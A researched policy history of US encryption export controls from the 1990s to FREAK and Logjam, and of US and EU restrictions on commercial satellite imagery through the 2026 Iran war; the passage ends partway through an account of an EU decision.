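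A munitions licence had to name the customer, and the State Department had no deadline for deciding. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the main exceptions. Products that handled only bank transactions could use keys of any length, and American-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for strong encryption. These exceptions suggest that the government wanted to keep foreign messages readable, as it said, rather than protect any company's market.

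### Two versions of the same program

Until July 1992, the NSA had in effect stopped American companies from exporting products with encryption, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). That month, the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to allow exports of mass-market software that used either of two approved methods, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys. To prove that its program complied, a company encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result.

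The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. From the start, critics called 40 bits too weak. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes one who said it would promote "a false sense of security".

Some companies made two versions, as AI companies now do with some models. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with encryption keys of up to 128 bits in the United States, and offered a 40-bit version for download anywhere. Downloading was easier, so many Americans used the weaker version too. Other companies made only the exportable version, because about half their sales were abroad and a second version would have needed its own marketing and support. A stronger domestic version would also have shown foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product.

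The rules therefore weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. The FBI told the Council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products at home. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the effect abroad.

### Breaking the short keys

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The last column below shows how long it would take to try all of them at 830,000 keys per second, the speed of a computer that a student used in 1996. On average, a search succeeds halfway through.

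| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke the 40-bit encryption on a test order that someone had sent to Netscape's online shop with an invented name and address. He found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

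The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, lasted a little longer. In 1996 the Council expected DES to be good enough for most uses for another decade. It assumed that computers doubled in speed every 18 months, so the 16 extra bits should have offset 24 years of progress. But an attacker could build a machine designed only to test keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built one for less than $250,000, and in July 1998 it found a DES key in under three days.

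### The 1996 study and key recovery

The National Research Council wrote its study at Congress's request. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified details. The council said wider use of encryption would do more good than harm because it prevented crime and industrial espionage. It wanted the government to relax export controls in stages, starting with 56-bit DES, and to raise the limit as computers improved. It said keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

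The Clinton administration pushed for key recovery in return for allowing longer keys. Under key recovery, an approved organisation holds a spare key or some other means of unscrambling a user's messages. Officials with legal authority could then read the messages without the user's knowledge. An earlier version, the Clipper system of 1993, stored keys with federal agencies and attracted few users.

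In December 1996 the administration moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set the new terms:

- Companies could still export 40-bit mass-market software after a review, which might take only seven days.
- For the next two years, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it submitted a plan to develop or sell products that had it. The Bureau checked the company's progress every six months.
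- Products with key recovery could go to all but seven countries after a review, provided that the Bureau approved whoever held the keys.

The plan encouraged companies to promise key recovery, which foreign customers had little reason to want. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration lifted restrictions on 56-bit exports to all but the seven countries. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* says it also stopped requiring key recovery plans. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, users around the world wanted 128-bit encryption.

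### Foreign products, downloads and printed code

By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign, and said the foreign products seemed comparable in quality to American ones. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious faults. One British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. However, the Council had no reason to think that American products of the same kind were better.

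Most foreign products also did nothing except encrypt. Customers preferred encryption built into a browser or word processor, and a government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. So although a determined buyer could get strong encryption abroad, ordinary users were unlikely to bother.

American companies had other ways around the rules. RSA Data Security, which had developed RC2 and RC4, announced a partnership with the Chinese government under which Chinese scientists would write new encryption software. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalled in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the company also hired foreign programmers to write some of its code, because strong encryption was easier to import than to export.

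Downloads were even harder to control. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a website could offer encryption software if it changed the file's name every few minutes and posted the current name beside a notice limiting use to the United States and Canada. This would not have stopped people in other countries from downloading the software, since they could also read the posted name.

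Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and its 1996 rules exempted printed source code but required a licence to export the same code on a disk.

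### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, an academic paper about the program and instructions in plain English. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Bernstein won in the district court and again in the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Two of the three appeals judges agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. The majority replied that computers can't run source code until another program translates it, and that speech is still protected when it also has a practical function.

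The court also objected to the licensing procedure because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications they passed to the President had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The ruling left open whether the government could control object code, the form into which source code is translated.

The decision never became a lasting precedent. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

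### The January 2000 rule

Members of Congress had introduced bills to free encryption exports since 1996, but none had enough votes to override a veto. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees that had to consider it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself.

Diffie and Landau think the administration changed the export regulations partly because Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. They add that anger over American eavesdropping had turned European governments against the controls, and that the US military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption. These pressures coincided in 1999, so it is difficult to say which was decisive. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided both a new law and a possible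 defeat in the Supreme Court.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private users everywhere except the seven countries. Most products still needed a technical review, but a company could usually ship 30 days after applying. Companies could also export widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments. People who published free source code only had to send the Bureau a copy of the code or the web address where it was posted.

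Other sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the rule did not count equipment for protecting national communications networks as retail. The US government no longer required weakened encryption for nearly everyone, and its restrictions now focused on the buyers whose messages it most wanted to read. In October it removed the waiting period and the special rules for government buyers on exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

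### Did the delay keep messages readable?

The security agencies' best argument was that the controls only had to delay strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected encryption to spread eventually. Until it did, they could read most foreign traffic, so each year of delay was valuable.

There is good evidence that the controls had some effect. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies offered software with encryption built in. The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, wrote that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years.

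They also explain why even a little weak encryption could have seriously hindered interception. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few per cent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the NSA could not have broken them all in that time. The agencies therefore benefited mainly because most people encrypted nothing.

But people might have encrypted very little even without the controls. The Council noted that few Americans used encryption either, which it attributed to both lack of interest and export controls. The United States is a poor comparison, because the controls also weakened products there. Better evidence comes from after the rules had changed, when Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption still protected only a "minuscule" share of the world's communications. This suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle,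 though new products also take time to spread.

The delay was probably least effective against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable. The export rules also left legitimate users without protection. A multinational company told the Council that intruders had copied computer files from its office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the office.

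### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA revealed an attack called FREAK, which forced modern browsers to use the old export keys. It exploited a feature of SSL, which Netscape had invented in the 1990s to secure web connections. American servers had to communicate with browsers that used strong encryption and browsers that used weak encryption, so the browser and server began each connection by negotiating which encryption to use. Many servers still accepted the export versions 15 years after the rules changed.

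The attack targeted RSA encryption, in which part of the key is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. An attacker who finds the primes can work out the rest. This is much faster than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be longer, and the export limit for them was 512 bits. Green describes the steps:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker between them changes the request to export-strength RSA.
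3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key.
5. The attacker finds the primes, reads the traffic and can alter it.

The mathematician Nadia Heninger broke such keys in about 7.5 hours each, using $104 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same key until they restarted, so breaking one key could expose many users. Green reports that 36.7 per cent of 14 million secure websites accepted export RSA. These included the public websites of the White House and the NSA, though an outside company hosted the NSA's.

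Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described a similar attack, Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the rules for the connection itself, so even a browser without programming errors was vulnerable. The attack targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key using a large prime number that anyone may know. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each new connection that used it in about a minute, including connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

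The danger was limited because an attacker had to control part of the network between the user and the website, such as a public wi-fi connection. Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the weak keys after 2000. Apple and other companies fixed the error behind FREAK, and the main browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes.

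## 1992 to 2023: American rules for withholding commercial satellite images

While the US government was arguing over encryption in the 1990s, it also had to decide how sharp a satellite picture private companies could sell. Until then, the best pictures had come from secret military satellites, and few people outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies had seen them. American companies wanted to sell pictures sharp enough to show a car, and French and Russian sellers were already selling coarser ones.

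### What a satellite picture shows

Satellite companies give a picture's sharpness as its resolution, in metres per pixel. At 2 metres, each pixel covers a square of ground 2 metres on a side, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, last updated in January 2002, defines resolution as the size of the smallest object a viewer can tell apart from others. Identifying the object usually takes several pixels.

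| Resolution | Pixels along a 40-metre airliner | Pixels covering a car | What a viewer can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 | Less than 1 | Runways, docks and large buildings |
| 2 m | 20 | About 2 | Houses and the shape of a large aircraft |
| 1 m | 40 | About 8 | Cars, but not people |
| 0.4 m | 100 | About 50 | The difference between a car and a truck |

Even 10-metre pictures have military value. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) mentions that by 1989 they had shown missile sites in Saudi Arabia, and that the Defense Department published others of Soviet airfields and naval bases. A 0.4-metre picture has 25 times as many pixels as a 2-metre picture of the same area. American spy satellites were still well ahead of commercial ones in 2001, with resolutions approaching 0.1 metres, according to FlightGlobal.

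### From a fixed limit to a licence

In the 1970s the US government limited civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 metres or worse. Pictures from its own civilian satellite, Landsat, were much coarser, but the CIA still worried in 1973 that China could use them to aim missiles. The limit became much less useful in 1986, when France launched SPOT, a satellite with a resolution of 10 metres. A few years later the Soviet Union began selling pictures from its military satellites, some with a resolution of about 6 metres.

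The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 opened the way for American competitors. Under the Act, a private company needs a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to operate an imaging satellite. The company must protect national security, respect the international obligations of the United States, and offer any government raw pictures of its own country at a reasonable price. The Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also runs the weather satellites, handles the licences.

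In *US Commercial Satellite Export Control Policy*, Brian Dailey and Edward McGaffigan disagreed about how carefully Congress had considered the bill. Dailey, who had coordinated the White House's position on it, said that the defence and intelligence agencies supported it after years of debate. McGaffigan, an aide to Senator Jeff Bingaman, replied that it had passed in the last hours of the session without a floor debate, and that the armed services committees had taken it for a routine Landsat bill. He also objected that NOAA was promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate.

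### Shutter control

President Clinton set the terms of the licences in March 1994 in a secret directive, PDD-23. The White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), the declassified text, includes these conditions:

- The company keeps a record of everything it has told its satellite to photograph in the past year, and lets the government see it.
- The government approves the satellite's encryption, so that it can keep outsiders from receiving the pictures in a crisis.
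- The company transmits pictures in a format that the government can also receive and use.
- The government may order the company to limit what it photographs or sells.

The last of these is shutter control. Under the directive, the Secretary of Defense judges whether national security may be at risk, and the Secretary of State judges whether international obligations or foreign policy may be. The Secretary of Commerce then consults them and decides whether to issue the order, which may go only as far as the situation requires. If they disagree, they can appeal to the President. Officials added this step on the day Clinton signed the directive, after the Defense Department objected to an earlier draft.

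These grounds are broad. The government only has to believe that its interests "may be compromised", and almost any embarrassing picture could affect foreign policy. Critics told the Congressional Research Service that "foreign policy" was too vague and that only actual international obligations should count. The government's lawyers also hadn't settled whether the Secretary of Commerce could let a company keep operating once Defense or State had set conditions for protecting national security or foreign policy. A memo to Clinton from his adviser Samuel Berger said that agencies disagreed about this, and the directive left the dispute open.

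PDD-23 set no fixed limit on resolution. Officials would judge each application separately and look favourably on satellites no better than those that foreigners were selling or planning. Berger explained in his memo that the American lead was shrinking and that the Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion a year by 2000. That April, Lockheed received a licence for Ikonos, a satellite with 1-metre resolution.

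### The purchase of pictures of Afghanistan in 2001

Lockheed's offshoot Space Imaging launched Ikonos in September 1999. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, Ikonos was the only satellite from which the public could buy 1-metre pictures of the country. The Defense Department's map-making agency, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), signed a contract with Space Imaging that took effect the same day.

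Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* gives the price as $1,912,500 a month. This seems to have covered only the exclusive rights, because AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations* says that NIMA paid another $20 per square kilometre for the pictures it received. It had to buy pictures of at least 10,000 square kilometres, according to UPI (2001), so the monthly bill was at least $2.1 million. The minimum area is under 2 per cent of Afghanistan. NIMA was paying mainly to control the pictures, though it may have ordered many more than the minimum.

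The contract covered all the time Ikonos spent over Afghanistan and a second country, which the agency did not name, according to *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson, 2001). It also covered pictures already taken since 11 September. Space Imaging promised not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" any of the pictures to others. NIMA could pass them to allied forces, other American agencies and aid organisations.

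NIMA renewed the contract for 30 days on 5 November and said that the pictures would stay private until at least 5 January. It let the contract lapse on 5 December and explained in January that "the situation had changed", according to *News briefs* (2002), a digest of space news. Secrecy News (2002) reported that by late February Space Imaging was offering the withheld pictures to everyone, including one of Kandahar airfield on 10 October, after an American strike. The exclusive purchase had delayed public access by more than four months.

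NIMA had practical reasons to want the pictures. Because they were unclassified, it could show them to new allies without revealing what its spy satellites could do. Pilots could also practise on simulated flights made from them. John Copple, the head of Space Imaging, said his company had started the negotiations. The two sides had been discussing a volume discount and priority service since August, before the attacks on New York and Washington.

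But a discount and priority service don't require exclusive rights. The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* reports that a NIMA spokesman told a trade newsletter "we didn't do it primarily to censor" and called the censorship "an additional benefit". The later release is more consistent with wanting to protect military operations than with wanting to hide evidence permanently. Still, by February most of the news interest in any particular bombing raid had passed.

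News organisations lost a source that they had only recently gained. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that Space Imaging had been selling them pictures for $500 each. When the Taliban said that bombs had hit a village and the Pentagon denied it, a 1-metre picture might have shown who was right, though few newsrooms had people trained to read such pictures. Reporters Sans Frontières called the contract "disguised censorship", but most editors complained more about the lack of access to American ground troops.

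Aid workers may have lost more. The United Nations had counted 229 groups of displaced people inside Afghanistan, and Ken Bacon, the president of Refugees International, said his organisation didn't know where they were. The contract allowed NIMA to share maps and pictures with aid groups, and several asked for them, but they had not reached an agreement when The Nation went to press.

The contract could keep 1-metre pictures off the market only because a single company sold them. France barred its company Spot Image from selling 10-metre pictures of Afghanistan to anyone but the French government. On 18 October, 11 days after NIMA's contract began, the American company DigitalGlobe launched a satellite with a resolution of about 0.7 metres. DigitalGlobe expected it to be ready in mid-January, about when NIMA announced that it would not renew the contract.

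### Why officials preferred a contract to an order

Space Imaging's licence already allowed the government to forbid sales, which would have saved it the price of the images, but officials had several reasons to pay.

The main obstacle to shutter control was the First Amendment. American courts almost never allow the government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. The Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to sue the first time the government used shutter control, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. Some lawyers thought the government would have to prove that an order would save lives, while others thought a general danger to national security was enough. The Bernstein encryption case had recently shown that judges could be hostile to licensing rules that gave officials wide discretion.

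Space Imaging had agreed to a contract, so the question did not arise. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, complained that the contract imposed shutter control "without giving me or the newsmedia a legal basis for suing".

Money was another reason. Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Defense Department, told Breaking Defense that it was legally unclear how much the government might owe after an order. An order could also have badly hurt a struggling company whose pictures the armed forces needed, whereas the contract gave it more income.

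Loverro said the government had never invoked its regulatory power of shutter control. Vedda (2017) says the same in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*, a paper from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre. Both were describing the years before the 2025 and 2026 restrictions over Ukraine and Iran.

The government did use the licences to limit the resolution of the images companies could sell, and at one time to make them wait 24 hours before distributing their sharpest pictures. These conditions applied whether or not there was an emergency. The unused power also had some effect on business, because foreign customers knew that an American supplier might have to cut them off in a crisis. It may have made Space Imaging readier to accept a contract, though there is no sign of that in Copple's account.

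### Shutter control by contract

The government bought out the market only once. NIMA didn't try to do so again when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Breaking Defense says this was because foreign companies were selling pictures by then, but that is probably only part of the explanation. According to Vedda, all the commercial satellites with a resolution of about 1 metre were still American when the Bush administration was writing the imaging policy it issued in April 2003. NIMA could therefore have kept the sharpest pictures off the market, but it would have had to pay two companies, and coarser foreign pictures would have remained on sale.

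In 2021 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the American spy satellites and had taken over the buying of commercial pictures in 2017, proposed to write the arrangement into its contracts in advance. Its draft would work as follows:

1. The director of the NRO designates an area, with the agreement of the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The company gives the government every opportunity to photograph that area, and all the pictures, from any of its satellites with an American licence.
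3. The company withholds those pictures permanently from everyone whom the government has not approved.

Under the draft, the area would be "significant" and the period "finite". The draft went further than the 2001 deal, after which Space Imaging could sell the pictures. It also left out the Secretary of Commerce, who decides under the licensing rules and whose department wants the industry to grow.

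The NRO said it would use the clause only in a national crisis and wanted more assurance than the licences gave. Some people in the industry found the clause reasonable and compared it to the agreements under which airlines lend aircraft to the Pentagon in an emergency. "You take Caesar's coin, you play by Caesar's rules," one said. Andrew D'Uva, a satellite consultant, pointed out that the bargain was worse for a company that made its money by selling the same picture many times. Others thought the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were trying to use the clause to win back powers they had just lost in a fight over new licensing rules.

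Such a clause also depends on the government being a large customer, which it had been for nearly two decades by 2021. SpaceNews reported that in January 2003 NIMA promised Space Imaging at least $120 million over three years. Later that year, according to NIMA (2003), the agency gave DigitalGlobe a contract that could exceed $500 million, for images with a resolution of 0.5 metres and the right to have its requests served first. A company with that much government income would find it hard to refuse a contract condition, even one that a court might have struck down if the government had imposed it by order.

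### Pictures of Israel

One American restriction applies only to images of Israel and is in force even when there is no crisis. In 1994, after a dispute over Israel and a planned American satellite called Eyeglass, 64 senators wrote to the Secretary of Commerce. They argued that American trade policy should not contribute to an "intelligence race". In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows American companies to take and sell images of Israel only if these are "no more detailed or precise" than images customers can buy elsewhere.

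The law doesn't specify a resolution limit, so the Commerce Department has to set one by studying the foreign market. For years it set the limit at 2 metres. Israel's supporters wanted to keep enemies from studying sensitive sites, but the limit also affected ordinary users of online maps and covered the Palestinian territories. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* notes that map services showed much of the surrounding region at about 0.5 metres. Zerbini and Fradley explain in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* that the American law had worldwide effects because American companies dominated the market.

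Zerbini and Fradley say the limit failed in 2012, when foreign companies began selling sharper pictures of Israel. But the Commerce Department had adopted a stricter test than the law's wording required. Foreign pictures had to be "readily and consistently available" in sufficient quantities, so the first few sales did not count. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) still left the limit at 2 metres.

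The limit changed in the summer of 2020. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) says that officials obtained sample images, checked that sellers were advertising their resolution honestly, and found several foreign sources offering a resolution of 0.4 metres. That became the new limit for both old and new images. Very few foreign companies could produce sharper images, and the department found that those were not yet easy to buy.

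An Israeli defence ministry official warned of a possible security risk, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). The old limit gave little protection against well-funded enemies, who could already buy 0.4-metre pictures abroad. It may have given more protection against small groups that relied on free online maps. Richelson cites an American intelligence report that militants in Yemen used Google Earth to plan an attack on oil facilities in 2006.

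Companies sometimes withhold more than the law requires. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Joe Morrison of the American radar-imaging company Umbra told Payload (*Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*) that if one corner of a picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt included Israel, Umbra applied the American limit on images of Israel to the whole picture. "There's absolutely no upside to testing the limits of this thing," he said. Umbra could lose its licence over a mistake, and a customer who received a blurred picture of Gaza had no way to appeal.

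### The loosening of 2003, 2020 and 2023

In April 2003 President Bush replaced PDD-23 with a new policy. The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) kept shutter control and directed agencies to rely on commercial pictures as much as practical. It encouraged American companies to build satellites better than any foreign ones, but let the government reserve the sharpest or fastest pictures for itself and approved customers. Under this policy officials gradually allowed companies to sell sharper pictures and dropped the 24-hour wait for pictures as sharp as 0.5 metres.

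The larger change came in July 2020, when a new licensing rule took effect. It applied to the whole industry a comparison much like the one Congress had required for Israel. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) describes three tiers:

- Tier 1: suppliers without an American licence, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same pictures.
- Tier 2: only other American licence holders offer them.
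- Tier 3: nobody else offers them.

The rule effectively ended shutter control for most Tier 1 companies, though the limit on pictures of Israel still applied. The government could put special conditions on a Tier 3 satellite for only three years, unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asked for longer. During those years the armed forces were supposed to find their own ways to cope, such as hiding equipment better. Clinton's 1996 GPS policy had similarly given them a deadline.

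Few companies were affected. In early 2023 NOAA counted 71 licences in the first tier, none in the second and 23 in the third, according to SpaceNews (2023). But those 23 covered the most capable satellites, where restrictions most affect what the public can see.

The first three-year conditions ran out on 19 July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) reports that NOAA removed 39 of them. For some kinds of imaging, less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface remained off limits. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a few other conditions, which NOAA did not describe, and must justify them again every year.

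The most important change was the removal of a limit on the resolution of commercial radar satellite images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. The Defense Department had insisted on the limit in 2020 for images sold to buyers other than the US government, because it feared they would reveal secrets about military bases, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Removing the limit let Umbra sell the 16-centimetre images its satellites could already take, instead of images at 25 centimetres.

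### Did the restrictions hand the market to foreign companies?

American companies have long said that the rules help their rivals. The Satellite Industry Association (2022), which represents them, complained that regulation and slow export licensing often put them at a disadvantage. Vedda, who had less to gain, thinks that many countries built their own satellites and parts because the United States treated nearly all of these as weapons for export purposes from 1999. In 2017 he listed about 40 imaging satellites from 12 foreign countries, in orbit or planned, with a resolution of 1 metre or better.

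The opposite argument is that licensing created the American industry. The 1984 law that preceded the 1992 Act had in practice kept private companies out. Once the government offered workable licences, an American company launched the first high-resolution commercial satellite within about five years. Dailey had argued for such licensing because he expected every country to have high-resolution pictures by about 2000 and thought the United States would be safer if its own companies supplied them.

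The US government granted licences for ordinary camera satellites that kept American companies ahead of foreign ones, and they were still ahead in 2017. For radar satellites, it long prohibited sales or restricted them so heavily that American companies stayed out of the market. Italy launched four radar satellites with 1-metre resolution between 2007 and 2010, and European companies built up a business while American ones had nothing to sell. The United States therefore seems to have lost the early radar market because of its restrictions. The claim that the restrictions also gave foreign companies the market for ordinary images is much weaker.

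The comparison isn't perfect, because the government also spent heavily on ordinary pictures. The Congressional Research Service found in 2002 that the industry had never made a profit and depended on federal purchases. It blamed high prices, uncertainty about shutter control, subsidised foreign satellites and competition from aircraft, which had about 90 per cent of the market. A licence might not have been enough without federal purchases. Several of the foreign satellites on Vedda's list also served their countries' armed forces, who would probably have wanted them whatever the American rules were.

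In the mid-1990s, McGaffigan had proposed instead that the United States agree on common limits with foreign suppliers before there were more of them. He counted only three that mattered, France, Israel and Russia. PDD-23 had told the State Department to work out how to raise the idea with foreign suppliers. Dailey objected that rivals would use such talks to slow American companies down and would ignore the limits once they had caught up. Japan's loose enforcement of the supercomputer agreement gave his objection some support. By 2017 there were 12 countries on Vedda's list, which made such an agreement much harder to reach.

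## 2025 and 2026: satellite images withheld in the Ukraine and Iran wars

By late 2023 the US government had lifted most of its standing limits on commercial satellite images. It was still the industry's largest customer, and it shared some of the images it bought with allies. In March 2025, three years into the Russian invasion, it stopped sharing them with Ukraine. A year later, during its war with Iran, it asked American companies to stop releasing images of much of the Middle East.

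### Ukraine's suspended access

President Trump had paused American aid and intelligence to Ukraine. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, the pause extended to unclassified pictures that the US government had bought from companies and supplied through its online platform. Because the government had paid for the pictures, it could decide who else saw them without having to order or ask the companies to do anything.

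On 11 March, about a week after the pause began, American officials agreed to resume sharing intelligence. Ukraine also had other sources of images. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity had paid the Finnish company Iceye to let Ukraine use a radar satellite. Ukraine could also download free pictures from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, but these are too coarse to show individual vehicles.

In May 2024, Ukraine had itself announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia might exploit them. The American suspension, by contrast, denied images to the country defending itself. CJR reports that after the suspension, companies such as Vantor, then called Maxar, saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data. Europe had similarly wanted its own alternative to GPS in the 1990s.

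### Planet Labs and the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, news organisations were using commercial satellite images to report things that the Pentagon had not. On 2 March CNN showed the smoking remains of an operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Other reporters used satellite images and videos to investigate a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which had killed about 175 people, most of them children. They concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. Trump denied that the United States was involved. A US military investigation later found the United States responsible, according to numerous news organisations cited by GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, in *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran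 War* (2026).

Many of the pictures came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose 200 or more satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Planet restricted access in three steps:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Area | How Planet described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | New pictures four days late | The Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | A hold that Planet announced itself |
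| 11 March | New pictures 14 days late | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Planet's decision, after talks with experts inside and outside government |
| 4 April | Pictures withheld indefinitely | An area the US government designated | A voluntary response to a government request |

Planet told customers in an April email that the government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Planet expected the policy to last until the end of the conflict, according to the email's text in The Free Press Journal. Until then, it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

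The email is the best evidence of what the government asked for. The Commerce Department, its licensing office, NOAA, and the two agencies that buy most of the satellite images declined to comment to CJR, and the White House offices it contacted did not reply.

The April hold also applied retroactively to pictures taken since 9 March. Under the two-week delay, pictures taken up to about 21 March should already have reached customers when the hold began, so Planet withdrew almost two weeks of pictures that it had previously considered old enough to release.

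A request gave the government more freedom than a formal shutter-control order would have. In its 2020 licensing rules, the government promised that such restrictions would cover the "smallest area" for the shortest time necessary. An indefinite hold on images of several whole countries would be hard to defend by that standard, but the promise does not clearly apply to something a company does voluntarily. CJR argues that an order would be largely safe from a free-speech challenge because it would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper. Lawyers disagreed about this when the question came up in 2001, and no court has had to settle it because the government only made a request.

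### Vantor and the smaller companies

Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, also limited who could use its pictures of the war. The company told GIJN that the government had not asked it to do this, and that it "may implement enhanced access controls" in times of conflict. In May a spokesman told CJR that Vantor had received no explicit request and that its policies had been consistent for many years.

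That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. The word "explicit" may explain the difference, since a company that works closely with officials can learn what they want without a formal request. Or Planet may have assumed that its competitors had received the same message. Three smaller companies, Iceye's American business, Satellogic and Capella Space, did not answer questions, and BlackSky declined to comment.

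Vantor was also selective about what it published. Early in the war it gave the media some sharp pictures, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. One of its executives wrote that when pictures are widely available, "it becomes much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days Vantor stopped releasing pictures of the Gulf.

The restrictions reached well beyond the war zone. Apollo Mapping, an American reseller, told customers in October that for six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images or elevation models of certain "security zones", some of them in Europe and North America. Its notice, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, attributes the zones to the conflict with Iran but does not identify who drew them.

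### A partial return in July

On 5 July the trade publication SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) that Planet was restoring access to its pictures of the Middle East. Two days later the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026).

Some pictures later became available again. Reuters distributed a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, and in early October Apollo Mapping said that the security zones had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. But in November researchers were still complaining that they could not get pictures of large areas.

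### The European Union's 24-hour delay

The United States also wanted to slow the release of images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, which provides its data for free. American officials could not use a licence or contract to do this, so they made a diplomatic request. That request led to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the only restriction of 2026 with a detailed official text.

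The process took seven weeks:

1. On 26 May the United States asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, for a 24-hour delay.
2. On 10 June a committee of national representatives supported the request.
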